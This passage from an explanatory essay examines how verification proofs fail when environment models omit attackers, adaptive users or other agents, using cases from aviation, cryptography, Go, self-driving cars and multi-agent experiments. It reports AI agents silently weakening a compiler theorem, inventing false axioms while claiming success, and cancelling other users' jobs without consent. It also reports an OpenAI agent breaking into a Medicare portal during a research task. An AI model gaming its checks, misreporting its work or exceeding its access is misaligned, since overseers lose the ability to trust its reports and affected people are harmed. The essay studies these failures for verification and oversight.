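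Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, ten aircraft approaching Reagan airport in Washington received an unusual series of TCAS alerts. According to 9colonne's *Possible cyberattacks on airliners*, there was no official explanation, and Italian researchers who studied public flight data found the pattern compatible with an attack on the system. People have also suggested a malfunction or accidental interference, so the finding does not show that an attack took place. False alerts are serious in any case because, as Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unknown Target*, pilots must follow TCAS instructions at once, even when they contradict air traffic control.

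The cause here is that the model omits the channel the attacker uses. Letting the intruder aircraft fly as aggressively as physics permits would not have revealed the omission, because the attacker has no aircraft.

### A helicopter with a hostile program on board

The best-known success comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed it in turn, described the results in 2017. The test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

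Its mission computer ran seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, which controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. The developers of seL4 had proved that its code meets its specification and that programs can affect one another only in ways the system's designer has permitted. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described. Much of the other software on board was unverified, so the engineers put it into separate compartments and relied on the kernel to keep it there.

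DARPA then hired professional attackers and made their task easier than it would be in reality by giving them full control of one compartment, which ran the camera software. They could crash that compartment, but they failed to break out of it or disturb the flight.

The model had included this attacker from the beginning. The kernel's proof places no restriction on what the programs inside a compartment try to do, so it applies whether a program is buggy or under an enemy's control. This is good evidence that such a proof can hold up in practice, though it comes from one team working for a limited time. The result also does not rule out hardware attacks such as Spectre, which can let one program read another's secrets but does not by itself give an attacker control of the helicopter.

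### A dispute about verified cryptography

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, maintains the libcrux library. Cryspen has proved that many of the library's modules run without certain errors and compute what a mathematical specification requires. Other parts have no proofs, including much of the code that adapts the library to particular processors or makes it easier to call.

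*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in code without proofs. One of these made the library give different results on different hardware and caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal.

Another flaw was in how hpke-rs counts messages. Some encryption methods need a different number for every message, and the library gets it from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the library began reusing numbers. With one widely used cipher, that lets an eavesdropper forge messages. The library also failed to reject certain malformed public keys, so an attacker could send one to force the supposedly secret value shared by two parties to be zero.

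The code that should have rejected the malformed keys was ordinary unverified code, which no proof covered. The failure therefore didn't come from an environment model that left the attacker out, even though only an attacker would send such a key.

The other four flaws are in specifications and proofs, which is more surprising. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company that calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains three of them. All concern ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, one computes

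(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

and rounds down. The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). With d = 1 it therefore expanded 0 to 832, when the right answer is 0. In a second place, the specification left out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation to another before adding it to others. The program itself was correct both times.

The third flaw was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers all fit into a single bit. By default, the build system accepts the slowest proofs without checking them, so no verifier rejected the lemma.

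Cryspen replied to Kobeissi's first findings on the day this post appeared. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that nobody had so far found one in the verified code. Whether the new findings contradict this depends on what counts as verified code. The ML-KEM arithmetic that users ran was right, but the proofs meant to connect it to the specification were partly unchecked, and parts of the specification were wrong. Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software, however, found no automated build that switches the slow proofs on, which is hard to reconcile with this claim.

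Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells audits and has since released a rival to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. In *The Verification Facade* (April 2026), the company raised its count to sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects and turned its criticism to the tools that produce the proofs.

A wrong specification is a different problem from a missing attacker or a missing channel. A verifier can only check a program against the specification it is given, and a mistake in that specification would matter just as much if there were no attackers.

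Bhargavan has described where bugs were found in an older library, HACL*. The library consists of 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which a compiler generates the program, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found errors in the unverified C. These are one developer's recollections, but they agree with Kobeissi's count of nine out of thirteen.

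Cryspen discloses one channel that its proofs leave out. Bhargavan says they do not show that the compiled program resists timing attacks, in which an attacker tries to learn a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to run. Programmers guard against these attacks by writing code whose running time does not depend on secrets, but a compiler may undo their work. Bhargavan asks users who worry about such attacks to contact the company before using the library.

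### A small file that broke a verified program

In 2026 the author of the blog kirancodes.me tested lean-zip, a program for compressing files that AI agents had written and verified in the language Lean. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x smaller than one gigabyte. Taken alone, this theorem has no attacker in it, because it concerns only compressed files that the program's own compressor has produced. An attacker would send a file that no compressor would ever produce. Whether the program can handle such a file without corrupting memory depends on other guarantees, largely those of Lean itself.

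*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes.me, describes a test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The blogger gave the job to an AI agent, Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults.

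Both came from a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives an absurdly large size for the data inside. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers uses that size without checking it, requests more memory than any computer has, and crashes. No theorems covered this part, so the cause was unverified code.

The other fault is in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read up to n bytes into them, overwriting the memory that follows.

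This code is also unverified, but it is harder to dismiss because every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. The sum wraps around for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of n, so a size chosen at random would trigger the fault about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Ordinary use might never expose it, but someone who has read the runtime's code can trigger it on the first attempt.

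The blogger compares the result with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified compiler. In that study, random testing found bugs in the part without proofs but none in the verified optimisation passes.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad players

Learned behaviour is usually backed by a track record rather than a proof. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, has an excellent record and plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it faced an opponent in every game, but that opponent was trained to play well, not to find KataGo's particular blind spots.

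Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and kept whatever worked. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it does not play Go well. Its main trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. A strong human player learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

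A follow-up from the same group, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from known attacks, alternating between finding new attacks and training against them, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attacks. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended program, and it won roughly 80 to 90% of its games, mostly with variations on the ring.

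KataGo's training games served as its environment model, and they left out the attacker. Adding the known attacks to those games did not close the gap, as Lowe's correction had for the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Lowe could follow the correction with a proof that covered every message the intruder could send. KataGo had no such proof, so the only way to find out whether another attack existed was to train another attacker.

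## What changes when the others are competitors, users or other AI agents?

Most parties an AI system meets want something for themselves, such as a loan, a gap in traffic or a share of a computing budget, and aren't trying to make the system fail. They can still invalidate a safety guarantee because they react to the system, as the train company at the level crossing did when it found that nobody checked its speeds.

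A proof that covers every move a party could make holds regardless of what that party wants. It may not hold if the modeller excludes some moves, or assigns them probabilities, based on how people behaved before the system was introduced.

### People who adapt to a classifier

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose whom to admit. But parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this kind of behaviour into a game with two players. One player, called Jury, publishes a classifier f, which gives each input x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other, called Contestant, may change x to some other input y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

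f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant changes the input only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants f to give the right answer about the original x.

Suppose the school wants pupils whose homes had at least 100 books to begin with, and each extra book costs 0.05. If it admits everyone with 100 books, families with as few as 61 will buy the missing 39 and get in. If it requires 139, families with 100 will buy 39 more, but families with 99 won't buy the 40 they would need, because those cost 2. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but many of their parents have had to buy useless books.

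School admissions differ from defending against an attacker in two ways. First, the school and a good pupil both gain when the pupil gets in, which is why Hardt and colleagues rejected earlier models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Second, the cost of each move limits what Contestant, here the pupil, will do, but this helps the defender only if the modeller knows roughly what that cost is.

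Hardt and colleagues tested how rough the estimate of spammers' costs can be, using 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They trained their classifier on a deliberately wrong cost function, then calculated how spammers with the true costs would respond. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when the spammers changed their messages only a little. The test shows that the classifier tolerates wrong costs, but because no real spammers took part, it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle spammers who don't respond as calculated.

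The school's problem is easy because the cost depends only on how many books a family buys. When the cost can take any form, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to classifiers that are only locally optimal.

### Predictions that change what they predict

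Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised the problem to any model whose use changes the data. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arise when people use the model with those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(z; θ).

No other settings would have a lower average error than θ* on the cases that arise when θ* is in use, so retraining on those cases gives the same model.

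Some systems have no stable model. For example, if an app predicts a jam on a road, drivers stay away and the road is clear. After retraining on that data, the app predicts a clear road, everybody takes it, and there is a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

They also proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, β how fast the slope of the error can change, and γ the least curvature of the error. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the data must shift by less than one unit for each unit of change in the model. If people react more strongly, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may then not exist, or may be very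 hard to compute.

A stable prediction can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose 30% of a bank's borrowers default if it charges them a high interest rate, and 10% if it charges a low one. A model that predicts 30% leads the bank to charge the high rate, and the defaults confirm the prediction. A model that predicts 10% leads the bank to charge the low rate, which also confirms the prediction. Both models are stable, and a bank that uses the first will never see data that contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability as optimality that the model's own data cannot refute.

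Fitting the environment model to fresh data after each deployment may therefore not be enough for a safety proof. If retraining never settles, each proof describes the surroundings that the previous version of the system produced. If it does settle, the proof may describe the surroundings correctly, but they may be worse than they needed to be.

### Driving among people who adapt

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, similarly argues that a simulator can be accurate for one driving program and wrong for another. Suppose a simulator predicts the first program's accident rate to within one in a billion. A new program might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator would miss those crashes if it didn't include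 the drivers' reaction.

They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, giving way and so on, together with explicit assumptions about other drivers. For two cars in one lane, the rear car needs a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can be sure of, and B the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 1, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is 56.5 metres. If the front car can in fact brake at 10, the rear car needs 61.5 metres, and the proof that it can't hit the front car no longer holds. Assuming unlimited braking would make the proof safe from such surprises, but the rear car would have to treat every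 car ahead as if it were standing still, which takes 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version of the proof for movement along the lane. The proof covers a front driver who brakes at any rate up to B for any reason, including spite.

Drivers who cut in are harder to deal with. RSS forbids reckless cutting in, but a driver who does it anyway leaves the car behind with less than the safe distance until it has dropped back. RSS guarantees only that the automated car will not be to blame for a crash, which may not be what its passengers mean by safety. How often and how closely drivers cut in depends partly on how they expect the car behind to react.

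*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the human drivers, and a difference of 1.7 metres remained when the speeds were similar. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymos, at 9% against 14%. The drivers cutting in were also typically going faster than the Waymo, so the gap would have tended to widen. The data don't show what drivers intended, and some of the difference may be because Waymos leave more room ahead.

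Experimental results are also mixed. According to the review *In the driver's mind* (2024), drivers accepted smaller gaps in studies that had told them how automated cars behave, but not in studies that hadn't. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) showed videos to 36 people and asked what they would do. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver, while defensive drivers treated both alike. Together, these results suggest that people exploit a cautious car once they know it is cautious, and that more people will know this as such cars become common. One Austin driver told InsideEVs (*Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*) that she goes ahead of Waymos even without right of way because she knows they will stop.

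Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra room, but drivers may respond to the extra room as well. Suppose they cut in 2 metres closer than they would in front of a human, plus another 0.4 metres for each metre of extra room. Engineers who keep adjusting the room to the latest measurements will choose 2 metres, then 2.8, then 3.12, and approach a stable value of about 3.33. If drivers took a full metre for each metre, the engineers would choose 2, 4, 6 and so on, and never reach a stable value. In practice, companies may change how their cars drive instead. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymos had become more assertive, so measurements of how people treat the polite version are out of date.

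None of this has made the cars dangerous overall. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) estimated that up to the end of 2024, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas, and were rear-ended 40% less often. A car can have a good record even when the assumptions in its proof are false, as long as it has enough margin.

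### Safe programs that fail together

Several systems can each have a valid proof and still do harm together. Suppose a trading program sells shares when the price has fallen by 2%, and its sale lowers the price by another 0.5% of the starting value. Its developer wants to prove that the program never turns a 2% fall into a fall of more than 5%. If the model of the market assumes that nobody else reacts, the fall reaches 2.5% and the proof succeeds. But if ten firms run the same program, all ten sell at 2% and the fall reaches 7%.

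No program has malfunctioned, and each still adds only 0.5 percentage points. But each developer wrongly checked the 5% limit as if the whole margin of three percentage points were theirs. That margin is enough for six such programs. Somebody has to know how many programs there are and add up their effects, and no single developer can do that.

Giving the programs different triggers can help. If they sell at falls of 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 2.5% and no other program reacts. But if the triggers are too close together, at 2%, 2.5%, 3% and so on, each sale sets off the next, and the fall again reaches 7%.

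An experiment with AI agents shows how much can depend on whether agents in a group act alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete up to eight jobs. Some groups received one number that all nine agents saw, and in others each agent saw a different number. The researchers used the same set of prompts in both cases and only changed which agents were grouped together. Groups of one model, Sol, completed 5.12 jobs on average with a common number and 7.25 with different ones. Yet the agents chose the most popular option almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 in one case and 158 in the other. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would have seen practically no difference. (Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever it saw, so different numbers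 didn't help it.)

### When two proofs rely on each other

A developer can include other systems in a proof by assuming that they behave as promised. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, uses it to state what the RSS rules require. The reasoning is sometimes sound even when it is circular, with one developer's proof for A assuming that B behaves as promised and another's proof for B assuming that A does.

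On a ring road where every car follows the RSS rule for distance and no driver brakes harder than B, a car can stop more abruptly than B only by crashing. Each car is therefore safe as long as the car ahead hasn't crashed, and this dependence continues around the ring back to the car we started with. The argument still works, because if there were any crashes, one would have to be first. Before it, no car would have stopped more abruptly than B, so the rear car's assumptions would all have been true, and by its own proof it could not have crashed. So there can be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also conclude that there would be no accidents if everybody complied with their rules, and they call this "utopia".

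The argument works only if the system starts in a safe state and each promise depends only on what the others did earlier. Without the second condition, it fails. Suppose two drivers on either side of an empty lane each promise to stay out of it at any instant when the other stays out. If both move in at once, their cars collide even though both drivers kept their promises.

It can also fail if the promise is that something good will happen eventually. Suppose two automated cars meet at a junction, each programmed to let the other go first. One developer proves that car A will eventually go if car B does, and the other proves the reverse. Both proofs are correct, but both cars wait forever. The argument from the ring road doesn't apply here because there is no first moment at which a promise was broken.

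Even the sound version is fragile, because one driver on the ring who ignores the rule can crash and stop dead, which breaks the assumption that the next car's proof depends on.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used several of Anthropic's Claude models to test whether a team is as safe as its members. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

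The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. These gaps poorly predicted the results on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others lost 12 to 17.

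No agent in these teams was hostile or had a rival goal. The coders mostly kept to their own modules. They tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, found fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix those they found. These three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the recommender. As with the trading programs, the safety requirement applied to the combined result, and nobody had been responsible for that. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

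In that study, all the agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users share a scarce resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models, and compared these teams of agents with a single agent that served all the users. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%. When the shared resource was appointments at a fully booked clinic, the teams found an urgent patient a timely appointment and rebooked the displaced patient in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

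Some of this was ordinary confusion. As teams on the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. But GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The runs with interference usually scored higher overall, so under a specification that covers only the group's total, the interference would count as an improvement. A proof about one user's agent would need an environment model in which other agents can cancel its jobs.

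With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 teams in the clinic closed the gap, reaching 95.3% and overtaking the single agent. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that when different people's agents happen to meet, there may be nobody to give such instructions or appoint a leader.

Competing agents can also do harm by cooperating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own before both gradually raised their prices again. A regulator who tested one program against sellers with fixed prices would not see this behavior.

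### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Officials said it was carrying out a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Without a private account or password, the agent made the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and press reports, says OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and told the government on 10 September,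 84 days after the break-in.

The agent here is closest to a strategic actor, because it pursued its task and used a route that happened to work. This was hardly an accident in the engineer's sense, since a random request to the server would almost never contain working instructions and the agent had to find them. The agent also doesn't fit the usual picture of an attacker, because nobody is known to have wanted to harm Medicare.

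Analysts who began their threat model by listing who would want to break into a page of public statistics might have found hardly anybody. A nondeterministic model of the portal that allows every request the public interface accepts would have covered the agent as well as any thief. OpenAI would face the same modeling question about the portal if it tried to prove that such an agent is safe. If its environment model described the portal as a service that only ever returns statistics, a verifier would conclude that no request the agent sends there can do any damage.

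## What happens when an AI or a regulated company writes the environment model?

Whoever writes an environment model decides which events the system has to withstand, and often the writer needs the proof to succeed. The writer may be a company that wants to sell the system, or an AI that its developers reward for finished proofs. For example, if OpenAI told a verifier that the Medicare portal only returns statistics, it would be describing the portal's purpose accurately, but it would also be making its own proof much easier.

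### How a model gets narrower without anyone lying

Adding an assumption to a nondeterministic model can only remove runs. If a system has been proved safe in every run the existing assumptions allow, it stays safe when another is added, because the proof already covers all the remaining runs. A new assumption can therefore make a failed proof succeed, but it can't make a successful proof fail. If whoever writes the model gains only from a successful proof, they have a reason to add assumptions and no reason to remove any.

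Any of these assumptions can rest on accurate data. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a cheaper controller for the level crossing, which can take up to 22 seconds instead of 20 to order the barriers down. The barriers need another 10 seconds, for a total of 32, but a train at 40 metres per second arrives after 30, so the proof fails. The manufacturer checks last year's records, finds no train faster than 36 metres per second, and sets the top speed in the model to 37. At that speed a train needs 32.4 seconds, so the proof succeeds. The records are genuine, and the new figure leaves a small margin above them. But trains are still allowed to travel at 40 metres per second, and a driver who wants to hit a car can go that fast.

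The figure of 37 could also be an innocent mistake. A modeller might have copied it from an old simulation to save time, or might never have learned that the line permits 40. The train's actual speed is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A checklist helps a modeller who didn't know to look up the limit, and faster tools help one who was short of time. Neither does much about an author who wants the proof to pass, because that author can make the checklist answers look as plausible as the model.

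The model's version history gives some evidence of motive. An assumption looks suspicious if it was added just after a failed proof and excludes exactly the run that made the proof fail. But engineers often have good reason to add such an assumption, for example to stop a traffic model from letting every car swerve at any moment. A reviewer would do better to ask whether the excluded run could happen on the real railway, which is easier to answer than why it was excluded.

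### Proofs made out of old tests

The largest recent example is a matter of convenience. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project in which Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of functions that other programs use for common jobs, such as decompressing a file.

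Experts can take a long time to write a specification for even one library. The project avoided this work by reusing fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed a fuzzer's altered inputs to a library. Many open-source projects already maintain them for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service.

In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for a RISC-V processor and adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Other software combines this program with mathematical descriptions of the processor and Linux to generate a theorem that the program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

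Claude's no-crash proof project covered 239 fuzz-test harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom reach. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By comparison, verifying the seL4 kernel alone took about twenty person-years.

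Claude could not narrow the environment model, because people had already written the harnesses and the descriptions of the processor and Linux. It could still have cheated by changing a library, for instance by making the library reject every input so that it never crashed. The project therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged every change for audit.

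These proofs do include an attacker, because each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, including files crafted with full knowledge of the code, like the 156-byte ZIP file that crashed lean-zip. The size limit is an assumption that an attacker could violate with a larger file, but it is stated openly, and the team can raise it and repeat the proof. The model also assumes a single thread of execution and a RISC-V processor, while most computers that run these libraries have other processors.

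### One harness, one pattern of use

Lim and colleagues object to the harnesses because a fuzz harness usually calls a few functions in one fixed order, so a theorem about it covers only that order. They illustrate this with an invented library that has functions to open, read and close a data stream.

The library keeps track of how far a program has read. When the program requests more bytes than are left, the library should supply only what is left, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total length of the stream. Suppose a program reads a 64-byte stream in pieces of 40. The first read copies 40 bytes and leaves 24. The second requests 40 again. Because 40 is less than 64, the library copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the data.

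The fuzz harness opens the stream, requests 64 bytes in a single read, and closes it. On a first read, the number of bytes left equals the total length, so the mistaken comparison gives the right answer. The harness never crashes on any input, and the proof is correct, but a program that reads the stream in pieces, as programs commonly do, will trigger the bug.

The researchers propose a "verification harness" that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects a function and a value to pass to it, and the harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a stream before opening it. A theorem about every input to this harness therefore covers every permitted order of calls. The proof would fail for the invented library because one input encodes the two reads of 40 bytes.

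They built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the old fuzz harnesses call 22.1% of a library's functions and the new ones call 89.3%. The figures are 58.0% and 93.2% for the widely used compression library zlib, and 6.5% and 100% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. The researchers left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large.

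These percentages count only which functions the harnesses call. The fuzz harness for one library, cgif, already calls every function but may do so in only one order. A function that no harness calls may still be correct. The percentages show how much the proofs leave unchecked rather than how many bugs remain there, though Lim and colleagues did find new bugs when they used their harnesses for fuzzing.

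So far the new harnesses are challenges for others, and the paper contains no proofs of them. They are harder to prove because a program may call the library any number of times, and each call leaves it in a new state. The prover has to find a statement that stays true after every call, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream".

AI agents also wrote these harnesses, with researchers reviewing the results, and even the paper's short example is narrower than intended. It allows only one open stream at a time, although the paper elsewhere counts several at once as normal use. It also sets each read length to a remainder after division by 64, so the length is never exactly 64 bytes, which the rules permit. These are probably simplifications, but a proof about this harness would not cover a bug that appears only with two open streams. According to the comment at the top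 of the code, every input is a permitted use. That is true, but a reader might take it to mean that the harness covers every permitted use.

The proposed theorem covers "every well-behaved client", where a client is a program that calls the library. A hostile client might read from a stream it has closed, or ask for more bytes than its memory can hold. Leaving out hostile clients is usually reasonable, because a program normally shares its memory with the libraries it calls and can do damage without calling them. It is less reasonable if an outsider can influence the order of the calls, for example when a web service lets its users write scripts. Then the library's rules are assumptions about the service, and somebody has to prove that the service enforces them.

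### When an AI changes what it has to prove

Claude could not alter the theorem in OSS-Verify. In other projects an AI has had that freedom and used it.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. This requires, among other things, that a program that runs forever still runs forever after translation. The standard way to prove this is to give each program a budget of steps and show that whenever the original uses up a budget of n steps without finishing, the translation uses up a budget of at least n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, an endless program must have an endless translation.

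This doesn't work for the stage in question, because a translation can take fewer steps than its original. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original and two in the translation. Claude avoided the problem by deleting "at least n" from the theorem and choosing a budget of zero. Any program uses up a budget of zero steps at once, so this part of the theorem would have held for any translation, good or bad. Claude did not report the change, which was discovered later during work on the top-level theorem.

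Claude also made errors in this project that look like oversights. In one part of the proof, it falsely assumed that two variables could never be the same, and it repaired the proof once the issue was clear. It did openly describe the difficulty with endless programs in a comment, with a counterexample. This case shows that Claude can conceal such obstacles without the proof checker detecting it, but not that it usually does.

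Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience on a larger scale in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. They removed the proofs from a verified version of a cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses, which left 1,178 gaps, and asked an AI agent to fill them. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the checks. The researchers audited the proofs by hand and found that 11 rested on axioms the agent had invented. The checker accepts axioms without proof, and 10 of these 11 were false for some inputs. Another 5 proofs broke other parts of the library.

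The agent's instructions forbade new axioms, damage to other modules, and changes to the specification. Only the last rule was enforced, by an automatic check, and the agent followed it through all 451 rounds of work. Every false axiom the researchers traced came from a long session in which the agent was rereading more and more of its own earlier output. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the task had been possible.

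The researchers then enforced every rule automatically and gave the agent a harder task: it also had to write the specifications for the library's internal parts. It finished in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467. The original development had taken three people five months. Letting the agent write internal specifications was safe here because people had fixed the library's top-level guarantees, and the proof of those guarantees fails if an internal specification is too weak.

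This protection can miss an attacker who was left out of the environment model. An auditor can find a counterexample to a false mathematical axiom by calculation, but not to the assumption "nobody forges a sensor reading", because it concerns people. An automatic check that compares the final theorem with the original can only preserve what the original contained, so if the people who wrote the original left out an attacker, the AI's work can pass every check.

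Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collect further examples in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). In one, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated the claim into formal language but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and the false claim can be proved. Nobody had asked for this restriction, and a reader could easily take it for a harmless technicality.

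An AI can also describe the wrong system. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on the underlying method, which had little to do with etcd's code. The leading AI models wrote descriptions that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46% of the time. A textbook model will usually leave out whatever a particular program does differently, and an attacker may be looking for those differences.

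### Asking an AI to model attackers

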